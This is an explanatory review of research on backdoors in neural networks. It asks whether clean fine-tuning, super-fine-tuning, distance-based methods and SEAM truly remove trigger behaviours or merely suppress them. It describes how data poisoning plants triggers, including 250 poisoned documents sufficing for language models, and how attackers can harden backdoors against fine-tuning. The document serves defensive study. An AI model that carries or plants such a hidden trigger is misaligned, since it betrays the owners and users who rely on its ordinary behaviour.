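# Whether Brief Fine-Tuning on Clean Data Removes a Hidden Behaviour or Only Suppresses It

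## What is a hidden behaviour, and what would it mean for it to be gone?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern of pixels, a word or some condition in a document. On all other inputs the network behaves as its owner expects. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described an early and much-copied example, a traffic-sign detector that recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

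Training a large network is expensive, so an owner who suspects a backdoor seldom wants to start again from scratch. A common remedy is to train the existing network a little longer on data the owner trusts, in the hope that this removes the hidden behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether it does. The behaviour may be gone altogether, or the network may have stopped showing it but still contain most of what produces it.

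### A patch and a false label

An image classifier is the simplest case. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) put a 3 × 3 pixel checkerboard patch in the lower right corner of 5% of the training pictures, about 2,500 of them, and labelled those pictures "airplane". They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the full training set.

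A network's output depends on its weights, some eleven million adjustable numbers in a ResNet-18. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times over. On the poisoned collection the loss has two parts:

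loss = (error on ordinary pictures, against their true labels) + (error on patched pictures, against "airplane")

Training lowers both parts and treats true and false labels alike. The patched pictures show cats, ships and everything else, and have only the patch in common, so the network learns to treat the patch as strong evidence for "airplane". Gu and colleagues saw this directly in a classifier of handwritten digits, where some filters in the first layer had become dedicated detectors of the trigger.

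The attacker in the CIFAR-10 case changes only the training data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, distinguishes this data poisoning from attacks in which the attacker also controls training. A contractor who trains a network for someone else can adjust the trigger and the weights to suit each other. So can a stranger who uploads a finished network for others to download, and Gu and colleagues even allow such an attacker to set the weights by hand. Min and colleagues consider data poisoning the more practical threat because it assumes less about the attacker. Data poisoning does not always need false labels, because an attacker can alter only pictures that already belong to the target class, without changing their labels.

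The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10%. For language models, the absolute number of poisoned examples can matter more than the rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model useless on command, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. This result does not hold for every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models that act as agents showed no sign of the backdoor after later training in runs with 250 poisoned documents. Each of those runs used a single random seed.

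### Two percentages, and why ordinary tests see only one

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that a model handles correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the planted behaviour. Min and colleagues' backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 94.04%, so it got about 9,404 of the 10,000 test pictures right. Its ASR was 99.99%, which means that when the patch was pasted onto the 9,000 test pictures that do not show airplanes, the network called all but about one of them airplanes.

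A ResNet-18 that had never seen a patched picture in training had a clean accuracy of 95.07% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.57%, meaning it classified about 51 of 9,000 patched pictures as airplanes. Ordinary error is enough to explain this, because a network that gets 5% of pictures wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes will call roughly 0.55% of them airplanes, with or without a patch. The clean network's ASR ranged from 0.57% to 0.90% across the four triggers that Min and colleagues tried. A purified model (a once backdoored model that has been through a removal method) therefore only needs to reach the ASR of a never-backdoored control, rather than zero.

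Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label, because a network with a low ASR can still misclassify patched pictures. For example, a repair might stop the network from labelling a patched cat as an airplane but leave it labelling the cat as a dog. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered pictures that receive some other wrong label.

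Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because it measures clean accuracy. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with single-target attacks on digits, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network without the backdoor. The two CIFAR-10 networks differ by about one point, and an owner with only one of them has nothing to compare it with. More test pictures do not help, because none of them carries the patch. Guessing the trigger soon becomes impractical, because a 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels can have 512 patterns in 900 positions, or about 460,000 candidates, and the attacker may have used faint noise across the whole picture instead.

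### What the defender has to work with

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes a defender who has the network's weights and a small set of clean data but knows nothing about the trigger. The clean data could be pictures the owner already keeps for testing. It should resemble the inputs the network is meant to handle, and there is too little of it to train a good replacement from scratch. Often the defender does not know whether the network has a backdoor and applies the treatment as a precaution.

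Without the trigger, the defender can easily check accuracy on clean data but can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), which is the quantity that matters. Researchers can report ASR before and after a repair because they planted the backdoor themselves.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the network's current weights, usually on a small dataset and for a few epochs (passes through the data). In clean fine-tuning, the data have correct labels and no triggers, so the loss no longer includes its second part, which covered patched pictures, and training doesn't directly reward or penalise what the network does with a patch. If the backdoor fades, this is a side effect of changes that reduce the loss on ordinary pictures.

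This side effect is called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages knowledge and skills that a network learned earlier. It is a nuisance for engineers who want one network to learn many tasks in turn, but a defender wants the network to forget the backdoor and nothing else. Some methods cause forgetting deliberately by training on wrong labels first and then restoring the main task.

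Gu and colleagues found early evidence that the side effect is unreliable. They retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on clean Swedish ones. The trigger then lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while the accuracy of a counterpart without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. However, the retraining left the earlier layers frozen, so any trigger detectors in those layers could not change. This makes the result weaker evidence about fine-tuning a whole network.

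### Removal and suppression

What would count as success? Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a formal definition. Let f_clean be the network trained on the clean task alone and f_purified the repaired one. Unlearning is complete when

f_purified(x) = f_clean(x), for clean inputs and triggered inputs alike.

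This condition is demanding, but it covers only a network's outputs at one moment. Two networks can give the same outputs on all these inputs and still have different weights, so they may respond quite differently to the next round of training.

A toy calculation shows how two networks can pass the same backdoor test but relearn the backdoor at very different rates. Suppose a network's tendency to answer "airplane" because of a checkerboard patch is a × b, where b is how strongly an early layer detects the patch and a is how strongly a later layer turns that detection into the answer. In the backdoored network, a is 1 and b is 5. A repair sets a to 0 but leaves b at 5. In a network that never had the backdoor, a is also 0, and b is perhaps 0.1 because some filter always responds faintly to a checkerboard. Both products are zero, so both networks pass the test. If each is then trained on one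 patched picture labelled "airplane", a grows fifty times as fast in the repaired network, because the gradient for a is proportional to b. The response is a × b, and b is also fifty times as large in the repaired network, so after one small step its response to the patch is 2,500 times as large as the other's.

The difference between removal and suppression therefore lies in the model's future behaviour. Removal means the behaviour is absent and the model relearns it no faster than a never-backdoored control learns it. Suppression means the behaviour no longer appears under the original trigger but returns more easily than the control would learn it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that handle both images and text: if a defence has removed the structure the backdoor depends on, the model should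 be harder to poison again.

An experiment in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows why comparison with a control is essential. It used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model while its original weights stay fixed. After Fu and Gao edited a backdoored adapter, its ASR was 0%. They then trained it on five poisoned examples, and its ASR rose to 100% after one epoch. The original model without any adapter, trained on the same five examples, was still at 0% after one epoch but also reached 100% after a second. A test made only after the second epoch would have found no difference between the two, and a test of the edited adapter alone could not have shown whether an old behaviour was returning or a new one was being learned.

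The choice of control also matters. When Fu and Gao gave the same treatment to an adapter trained on harmless data, its ASR was only 41.7% after two epochs. Harmless training had made the model more resistant than the bare original. A fair control for a purified model should therefore have a similar history but no backdoor, and researchers do not always have such a model.

This standard is arguably too strict for a network whose weights will never change again and whose inputs come only from trusted people. If the planted behaviour never appears in use, the owner of such a network may reasonably not care how quickly someone could teach it again, since an attacker with enough poisoned examples can teach it to any network. The standard is much easier to justify for a published model that others will fine-tune on their own data, or for one that accepts inputs from anybody.

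### Three kinds of revival

Revival is the return of a behaviour that had stopped showing. It can happen during further clean training, even with no trigger in the data, so an owner who adapts a purified model to a new task might bring the backdoor back without an attacker's involvement. Something similar happens in ordinary forgetting. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a language model two sets of facts about invented people and then trained it only on new people. Recall of one old set collapsed, then partly recovered as the same training continued, although the data included none of the old facts. Recall later declined again, slowly and for good. They conclude that one cannot tell from accuracy at a single point in training whether knowledge is erased or only hidden.

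A hidden behaviour can also return if later training data contains a few triggered examples. An attacker may have put them there, or the owner may have reused the contaminated source. A relearning test simulates this under controlled conditions. The number of triggered examples has to be small. Min and colleagues, who used five, warn that ten patched images would considerably raise the attack success rate (ASR) of even a clean CIFAR-10 network.

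Altering the trigger can reveal a remaining backdoor without any further training. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, took defended models on which the original trigger had stopped working and searched for a slight change that would make it work again. They found such changes for many attacks and defences, and describe the backdoors as dormant. This test also needs a control, because small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool networks that never had a backdoor. When Min and colleagues ran a related search, their first version also fooled the clean network, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this.

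A model can pass one of these tests and fail another because each test acts on a different part of what remains of the backdoor. In the toy network with a at 0 and b at 5, clean pictures contain no patch, so they produce no gradient for either number. Clean training would neither revive nor destroy the backdoor, however long it continued, and a handful of patched pictures would still restore it quickly. In a real network, the weights that detect the patch also help process ordinary pictures, so clean training changes them and may weaken or strengthen the backdoor. An altered trigger exposes a different remnant. If a repair has stopped the early layer from detecting this exact checkerboard but has left a at 1, the original patch does nothing, but a slightly different patch that the layer still detects immediately produces "airplane".

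## What does clean fine-tuning alone do to a backdoor?

Clean fine-tuning can change a network only through the errors it still makes on clean data. A backdoored network makes few of these errors because it already classifies ordinary pictures well, and the defender's small clean set usually resembles the original training data or is drawn from it.

Fine-tuning hardly moves a network's weights when the network already fits the data. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's score for that label is p − 1. An untrained ten-class network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient is about −0.9. Once the network has fitted a picture and gives its label a probability of 0.99, the gradient is −0.01, ninety times smaller. The gradients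 for all the weights are computed from these output gradients, and each training step changes a weight by its gradient times the learning rate, which the defender chooses.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images). Its attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and its clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. In the last convolutional layer, the size of the weights barely changed for most of the 512 neurons. The gradients were tiny and no larger for the neurons that respond most to the trigger than for the rest, so training on clean data did not single out the backdoor.

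### Eight attacks, one remedy

That experiment used a hard trigger. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of attacks in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. They planted eight kinds of backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18, a close variant of the ResNet-18, with a poisoning rate of 10%, then fine-tuned each network on 5% of the clean data at a learning rate of 0.01. They repeated seven of the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes.

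| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy, before → after | CIFAR-10 ASR, before → after | Tiny ImageNet ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square in a corner | 91.32% → 89.96% | 95.03% → 1.48% | 0.09% |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each picture | 90.67% → 93.12% | 98.26% → 1.72% | 1.65% |
| SIG | Wave-like stripes | 84.48% → 90.80% | 98.27% → 2.37% | not run |
| Trojan | Pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 93.42% → 92.42% | 100.00% → 5.99% | 0.50% |
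| WaNet | Slight warping of the picture | 91.25% → 93.48% | 89.73% → 17.10% | 0.19% |
| SSBA | Near-invisible pattern, different for each picture | 92.88% → 92.14% | 97.86% → 74.79% | 91.57% |
| LF | Smooth pattern without sharp edges | 93.19% → 92.37% | 99.28% → 78.44% | 94.87% |
| Blended | Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 93.47% → 92.78% | 99.92% → 96.11% | 97.73% |
| Average | | 91.34% → 92.13% | 97.29% → 34.75% | 40.94% |

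None of the eight CIFAR-10 networks ended near the average ASR of 34.75%. Five ended below 20% and three above 70%. The split is sharper on Tiny ImageNet, where four networks ended below 2% and three above 90%. The Tiny ImageNet average is higher mostly because it leaves out SIG, an attack that fine-tuning works well against. Without SIG, the CIFAR-10 average would be 39.4%.

Why does fine-tuning dispose of BadNets but not Blended? The BadNets trigger is a 3 × 3 white square in the bottom right corner, so it covers 9 of a picture's 1,024 pixel positions. The Blended trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty mixed into the whole image:

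new pixel = 0.8 × original pixel + 0.2 × cartoon pixel

A network can recognise the cartoon from many faint cues, such as outlines and patches of colour, and it probably detects them with much the same filters it needs for ordinary pictures. Clean fine-tuning preserves those filters because the main task depends on them. Detection of the white square may depend on a few specialised filters, which a small disturbance can disable. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. It also can't be complete, because SIG and WaNet alter the whole picture too, and fine-tuning greatly weakened both.

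Fine-tuning also seems to lower ASR more when the network still has something to learn from clean data. In three of the CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy rose during fine-tuning, and all three ended with a low ASR. SIG is the clearest case. Its clean accuracy was 84.48%, several points below that of the other networks. SIG leaves labels alone and alters only pictures of the target class, airplanes, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, every airplane in the training set has stripes, so the network was never trained on an ordinary one. The loss on the defender's clean airplanes was therefore large, which gave fine-tuning errors to correct.

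The Input-aware attack allows a rough comparison between two papers. Lin and colleagues' network started at 90.67% clean accuracy and improved, and its ASR fell to 1.72%. Zhu and colleagues used the same architecture, learning rate and amount of clean data, but their network started at 94.03% and had no room to improve. Its ASR was still 65.85% after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning does little to a network that already fits the clean data. However, fine-tuning also removed the BadNets and Trojan responses without any gain in accuracy, so room for improvement isn't necessary for this to happen.

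The two papers also report different results for Trojan on CIFAR-10 (5.99% against 35.50%), but in both, Blended, LF and SSBA survive. Architecture also makes some difference. In VGG19-BN, an older design, Lin and colleagues measured 27.59% for BadNets and 86.82% for Blended after fine-tuning.

Clean fine-tuning also removes some backdoors and leaves others in networks trained on larger images. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-50 networks on 1% of the data from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Blended kept an ASR of 99.9%, and Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, kept 92.3%. WaNet fell to 0.0% and BadNets to 0.7%. The BadNets network's clean accuracy fell from 76.46% to 52.5%, a much larger loss than on CIFAR-10. Results also vary across speech models. In *You Are the Trigger*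 (2026), clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor from the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, but in a multimodal system it only lowered the backdoor's average success rate from 46.5% to 32.5%.

### Larger steps, more data, longer training

If fine-tuning fails because the weights barely move, a defender can try to move them further. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case that this is enough. It distinguishes three situations in which somebody uses a network from an untrusted source, and fine-tuning has very different effects in each.

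In one, the user downloads an encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical descriptions, and adds a classifier on top. Sha and colleagues took a backdoored encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to another image dataset, STL10. When they trained only the added classifier, the ASR was 99.8%. When they trained the whole network, it dropped to 12.7% within one epoch. Users often train the whole network anyway for better accuracy, so this protection requires no extra work.

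Clean fine-tuning can also adapt a finished classifier to new classes. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-100 networks on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate of BadNets fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch. It stayed around 20% from the twentieth epoch onward and was 22.1% after the hundredth.

Backdoors are hardest to remove in the situation Lin and colleagues studied, where the network already does the job the user wants. Sha and colleagues tested this situation using a clean copy of the entire training set, twenty times as much data as Lin and colleagues used. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the Blended attack still had an attack success rate of 97.8%. So even training for a long time on a lot of clean data doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be removed if the learning rate stays low.

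The learning rate made the largest difference. At 0.0001, the ASR stayed high for 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoor faded gradually over the same period, and at 0.1 it was gone after one epoch. However, high learning rates also reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary images, and a small clean set may not be enough to restore it. Lin and colleagues had this problem with their own method, which deletes suspect weights before fine-tuning. With 5% clean data, average clean accuracy was 91.70% at a learning rate of 0.01 but only 79.43% at 0.1.

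Sha and colleagues' remedy, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again for about ten epochs, then moves it between 0.0003 and 0.001 for the rest of the training. The high rates are meant to disrupt the backdoor and the low ones to restore accuracy. With the full training set, this reduced the Blended attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 8% while clean accuracy stayed at 93.7%, and it took roughly five minutes on one processor. Sha and colleagues regard 8% as about how often the network would choose the target class for clean pictures. That is reasonable if their test includes pictures from the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the test excludes them, a network that never had a backdoor should score below 1%, so a score of 8% would mean that some of the backdoor remains.

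The method needs more data than most defenders have. With 20% of the training set (10,000 images), it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR was still 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work again in almost every case with the smaller set, but clean accuracy after the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 dropped from 91.9% to 88.1%. The defender has to choose how much accuracy to give up without knowing how that affects the ASR.

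Plain fine-tuning also usually works better with more data, though the gains are gradual. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 1%, 5% and 10% of the clean data left the Blended attack with an ASR of 87.98%, 82.22% and 77.20%, and SSBA with 94.87%, 90.04% and 65.32%. Some of this improvement may come from more training steps rather than more varied data, because at a fixed batch size, ten times as many pictures means ten times as many steps per epoch. The Trojan attack did not follow this pattern, with an ASR of 99.70% on 1% of the data, 35.50% on 5% and 99.61% on 10%. Chance differences between runs are the most likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason for 5,000 pictures (10%) to do so much worse than 2,500 (5%). A single good result is therefore weak evidence that the same fine-tuning will work again.

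### A region where both losses are low

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, describe the failure in terms of where fine-tuning ends up. A defender who knew the trigger would want to minimise

(error on clean pictures, against true labels) − (error on triggered pictures, against the target label)

The second error, called the backdoor loss, is low while the backdoor works. It is subtracted in the objective, so minimising the objective favours a higher backdoor loss. Plain fine-tuning leaves this term out because the defender has no triggered pictures. It can therefore end at any weights that give a low clean error, including weights that also give a low backdoor loss, and a backdoored network starts with such weights.

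To see what happens along the way, Wei and colleagues drew a straight line through the space of possible weights, from the backdoored network to the fine-tuned one and then the same distance again beyond it:

weights at t = starting weights + t × (fine-tuned weights − starting weights)

Here t = 0 is the backdoored network, t = 1 is the fine-tuned one, and t = 2 is twice as far from the start. The experiment used all the clean data available, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. For three of four attacks (WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, but not BadNets), the clean loss fell steadily between t = 0 and t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the ASR fell, with little harm to the clean loss, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

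A standard approximation suggests why moving further from the starting weights helps. If those weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, its slope is zero, so the loss grows with the square of t. Its rise at t = 2 is then about four times its rise at t = 1. The approximation holds only close to the starting weights, and Wei and colleagues offer it as an aid to understanding rather than a proof.

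Their results also show that fine-tuning does not always get stuck in this way. In their main comparison, plain fine-tuning on 5% of the data reduced the ASR to 1.72% for Input-aware and 17.10% for WaNet, even though both are among the three attacks whose backdoor loss stayed flat along the line. These fine-tuning figures match Lin and colleagues' exactly, so they aren't an independent replication. The solution that fine-tuning reaches evidently depends on how the defender runs it.

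### Pushing the weights away

Several methods keep the simplicity of fine-tuning but add something that forces the weights to move. Zhu and colleagues' version builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step has two parts. The method first finds a small shift of the weights that makes the clean loss as bad as possible, and computes the gradient at that shifted point. It then applies this gradient to the original weights. In symbols, it seeks

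min over w of [max over ε of L(w + ε)], where √(Σ (ε_i / w_i)²) ≤ ρ

L is the clean loss, w the weights, ε the shift and ρ a limit on its size. The limit is relative to the size of each weight, so large weights can shift further, and Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. The gradient is also no longer tiny, because the network fits the clean data less well at the shifted point. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 1.16%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 55.75%.

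Feature shift tuning addresses backdoors planted with few poisoned examples. At a low poisoning rate, the network's internal features for triggered and clean pictures become entangled, so the final layer processes both with much the same weights, and fine-tuning on clean pictures changes those weights little. The method adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the similarity between the final layer's current and original weights. This pushes the weights away from their backdoored values, and the features in earlier layers shift to match. About ten epochs are enough. Entanglement at low poisoning rates can explain only part of why plain fine-tuning fails, since Lin and colleagues found that it failed against Blended, LF and SSBA at a poisoning rate of 10%.

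Distance-Driven Detoxification, Wei and colleagues' method, looks for weights as far as possible from the starting ones while keeping the clean loss below a threshold. With their threshold of 0.1, the network must still give the correct label a probability of about 90% on a typical clean picture. They measure the distance only in the final linear layers, because moving every weight away would make the network overfit the small clean set. They also fix the overall size of those weights, because multiplying them all by the same number could increase the distance but would usually leave the classification unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the method left an average ASR of 0.46% across seven attacks, with a clean accuracy of 91.93%, while plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.86%, with a clean accuracy of 92.09%.

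An attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. Wei and colleagues simulated this by training the backdoored network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which places it in a broad, flat region of the loss landscape that is hard to leave. For the most strongly hardened Blended backdoor, the attack success rate was still 82.17% after plain fine-tuning, 91.93% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning and 95.23% after super-fine-tuning. It was 12.64% after feature shift tuning and 2.74% after Wei and colleagues' own method. These last two methods explicitly push weights away from their starting values, and they did far better than those that only change the size or direction of the steps. This is good evidence that distance from the starting weights matters, although it comes from the inventors of one of the methods and covers only two types of trigger.

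Moving the weights further from the backdoored model can also reduce clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues' method has a setting for how heavily it penalises clean loss above the threshold. Raising this from 1 to 40 increased average clean accuracy over three attacks from 90.02% to 92.49%, but average ASR rose from 0.16% to 9.40%, and ASR for the Blended attack reached 23.36%. A defender who tuned the setting by clean accuracy alone would pick 40, which had the highest average ASR of the values tested.

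Feature shift tuning and Distance-Driven Detoxification both apply their push at the end of the network. The earlier layers train only on the clean loss, so nothing directly pushes them to stop detecting the trigger. In the toy network with the response a × b, this amounts to changing a, while b, the strength of detection, may stay large.

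## How does making a network forget everything first, then re-training it, work?

Clean fine-tuning leaves some backdoors in place because a network that already classifies clean pictures well has few errors left to correct. Zhu and colleagues, a different group from the developers of sharpness-aware fine-tuning, designed Selective Amnesia (SEAM) to create errors deliberately. SEAM first trains the network on clean pictures with wrong labels until it can barely classify anything, then on correct labels until its accuracy returns. The wrong labels should damage both the main task and the backdoor. The correct labels should then restore only the main task, since the recovery data contains no triggers.

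### Wrong labels, then correct ones

The forgetting step needs very little data. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 50 pictures, equal to 0.1% of the training set's size. At the start of every epoch, SEAM gives each picture a new random wrong label, so a cat may be labelled "ship" in one epoch and "truck" in the next. If the wrong labels stayed the same, the network could memorise 50 answers and change little else. Because they keep changing, the network does best by dividing its probability evenly among the nine wrong classes.

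Wrong labels also produce much larger gradients than correct ones. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and about 0.001 for each of the other nine classes. With the correct label, the gradient for the "cat" score is only −0.01. With the label "ship", it is +0.99, and the gradient for the "ship" score is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. The same picture therefore has about a hundred times as large an effect on the weights. Zhu and colleagues argue from a simplified mathematical model that no other labelling of the same pictures would cause more forgetting.

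After each epoch, SEAM measures accuracy on the forgetting pictures, against their true labels, and stops once it falls below

threshold = min(2 / number of classes, 0.6)

With ten classes, the threshold is 20%, twice the accuracy of guessing. With two classes, doubling the accuracy of guessing would give 100% and the forgetting step would end almost immediately, so the threshold is capped at 60%. Forgetting typically takes fewer than ten epochs, or fewer than 20 weight updates for 50 pictures in batches of 32.

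The recovery step trains the network on a separate set of clean pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 this set has 5,000 pictures, 10% of the training set's size, and recovery takes at most 100 epochs. It stops early once accuracy exceeds 97% of the original model's, which is 92.26% for a network that started at 95.11%. SEAM measures this accuracy on the recovery pictures themselves, so a network could reach the target partly by memorising them. This does not seem to have been a serious problem with 5,000 pictures, because accuracy on separate test pictures ended within 2.5 points of its starting value in all the main experiments.

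SEAM also does little harm to a network without a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues treated four clean CIFAR-10 networks, and each lost between 0.7 and 1.5 points of accuracy.

### One number for two goals

Ruining a network is an easy way to lower its attack success rate (ASR). *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, reports this problem with an early version of one defence, which deletes neurons. Some networks were left with 10% clean accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, but still met the study's criterion for removal because it only limited ASR. A network that has just been through SEAM's forgetting step, before re-training, could pass such a test too.

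Zhu and colleagues therefore combine accuracy and ASR in a measure they call Fidelity:

Fidelity = (accuracy after − ASR after) / accuracy before

One of the CIFAR-10 networks was a VGG16, an older image classifier, with a backdoor planted by the TrojanNet attack. SEAM lowered its accuracy from 95.11% to 94.25% and its attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 3.67%. The resulting Fidelity is (94.25 − 3.67) / 95.11 = 95.24%. Before treatment, the same formula gives (95.11 − 100) / 95.11, or about −5%.

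A low Fidelity score can mean either lost accuracy or a surviving backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues gave SEAM clean data equal to 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, its Fidelity on a ResNet18 was 85.04%. That network started at 96.50% accuracy, so the gap between accuracy and ASR after treatment was about 82 points. The network might have had 82% accuracy and no backdoor, or 95% accuracy and an ASR of 13%. The second seems more likely, because clean networks lost only about one point of accuracy when treated with a similarly small dataset.

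### Results on image classifiers and TrojAI

The main experiments covered three image datasets, four network designs and two attacks. The Reflection attack adds pictures with artificial reflections to the training data. TrojanNet trains a small separate network to recognise a 4 × 4 pixel patch and merges it with the victim network just before the final layer. Fidelity was at least 95.24% in all 24 combinations. Final ASR was below 1% on handwritten digits and traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.17% and 2.22% for Reflection and between 2.34% and 3.67% for TrojanNet.

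The CIFAR-10 figures are low but may still be higher than for a never-backdoored control, which was below 1% in Min and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues calculated ASR only on images from one randomly chosen source class per attack. If that class resembled the target class, ordinary misclassifications alone could produce an ASR of a few per cent.

TrojAI, a US government competition for detecting backdoors, provided a much larger collection of models. Its organisers supply only a handful of clean examples per class with each model. SEAM used these examples, which together came to about 0.1% of the training data, for both forgetting and re-training. Zhu and colleagues compared SEAM with two older methods. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that seem to contribute least and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and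 then trains the network on correctly labelled pictures that contain it.

| TrojAI round | Task | SEAM Fidelity | Fine-pruning Fidelity | Neural Cleanse Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Image classification | 89.84% | 71.33% | 53.42% |
| 4 | Image classification, subtler triggers | 88.75% | 72.81% | 54.15% |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 88.30% | 64.49% | 67.27% |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 89.16% | 63.39% | 64.18% |
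| 7 | Finding names in text | 92.65% | 67.13% | 61.90% |

Zhu and colleagues give SEAM's Round 4 figure as 88.75%, the figure above, in their results table and their comparison with other methods, but as 86.75% in an earlier passage. The difference doesn't affect the ranking. SEAM was also far quicker, taking 39 to 49 seconds per model, while the other methods took between 34 and 87 minutes.

The text results are weaker evidence about language models than they may appear. In Rounds 5 and 6, each model is a pre-trained language model with a small classifier on top, and training changed only the classifier, so any backdoor was in the classifier. Round 7 is a better test because training also changed the language model.

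### How much better than fine-tuning?

Zhu and colleagues also compared SEAM with fine-tuning for removing the TrojanNet backdoor from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. With clean data equal to 10% of the training set, Fidelity was 96.21% for SEAM and 44.29% for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning left accuracy roughly unchanged, that score corresponds to an attack success rate of about 53%.

This fine-tuning baseline is probably weaker than it needs to be. It trained only the last two layers, and Sha and colleagues found that training the whole network can make a very large difference for their backdoored encoder. A second baseline, which continued training on the clean data, did slightly worse at 40.11%, so the restriction to two layers cannot be the whole explanation. The learning rate may matter more, because it strongly affected the results in Sha and colleagues' tests.

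This comparison may understate how well fine-tuning works. It also tested neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the network and then uses the copy as a teacher for the original. Zhu and colleagues measured a Fidelity of 81.24% for distillation, 37 points above fine-tuning. But *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that ran many defences under the same conditions, found that the two methods performed about equally well. If well-run fine-tuning matches distillation here too, SEAM's advantage over fine-tuning with 10% clean data is nearer 15 points than 52.

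SEAM's advantage is more convincing when clean data is scarce. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SEAM's Fidelity was 89.04%, compared with 56.35% for distillation. With 0.1%, the figures were 85.04% and 18.61%.

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can make a network forget and then recover, even when every label is correct. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Clean accuracy dropped to almost nothing in the first epoch or two, then climbed to only about 80% with 2,000 clean pictures and about 60% with 1,000. SEAM used about 50 pictures, and its Fidelity of 85.04% implies an accuracy of at least 82%. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that wrong labels do less lasting damage to the main task than very large training steps do.

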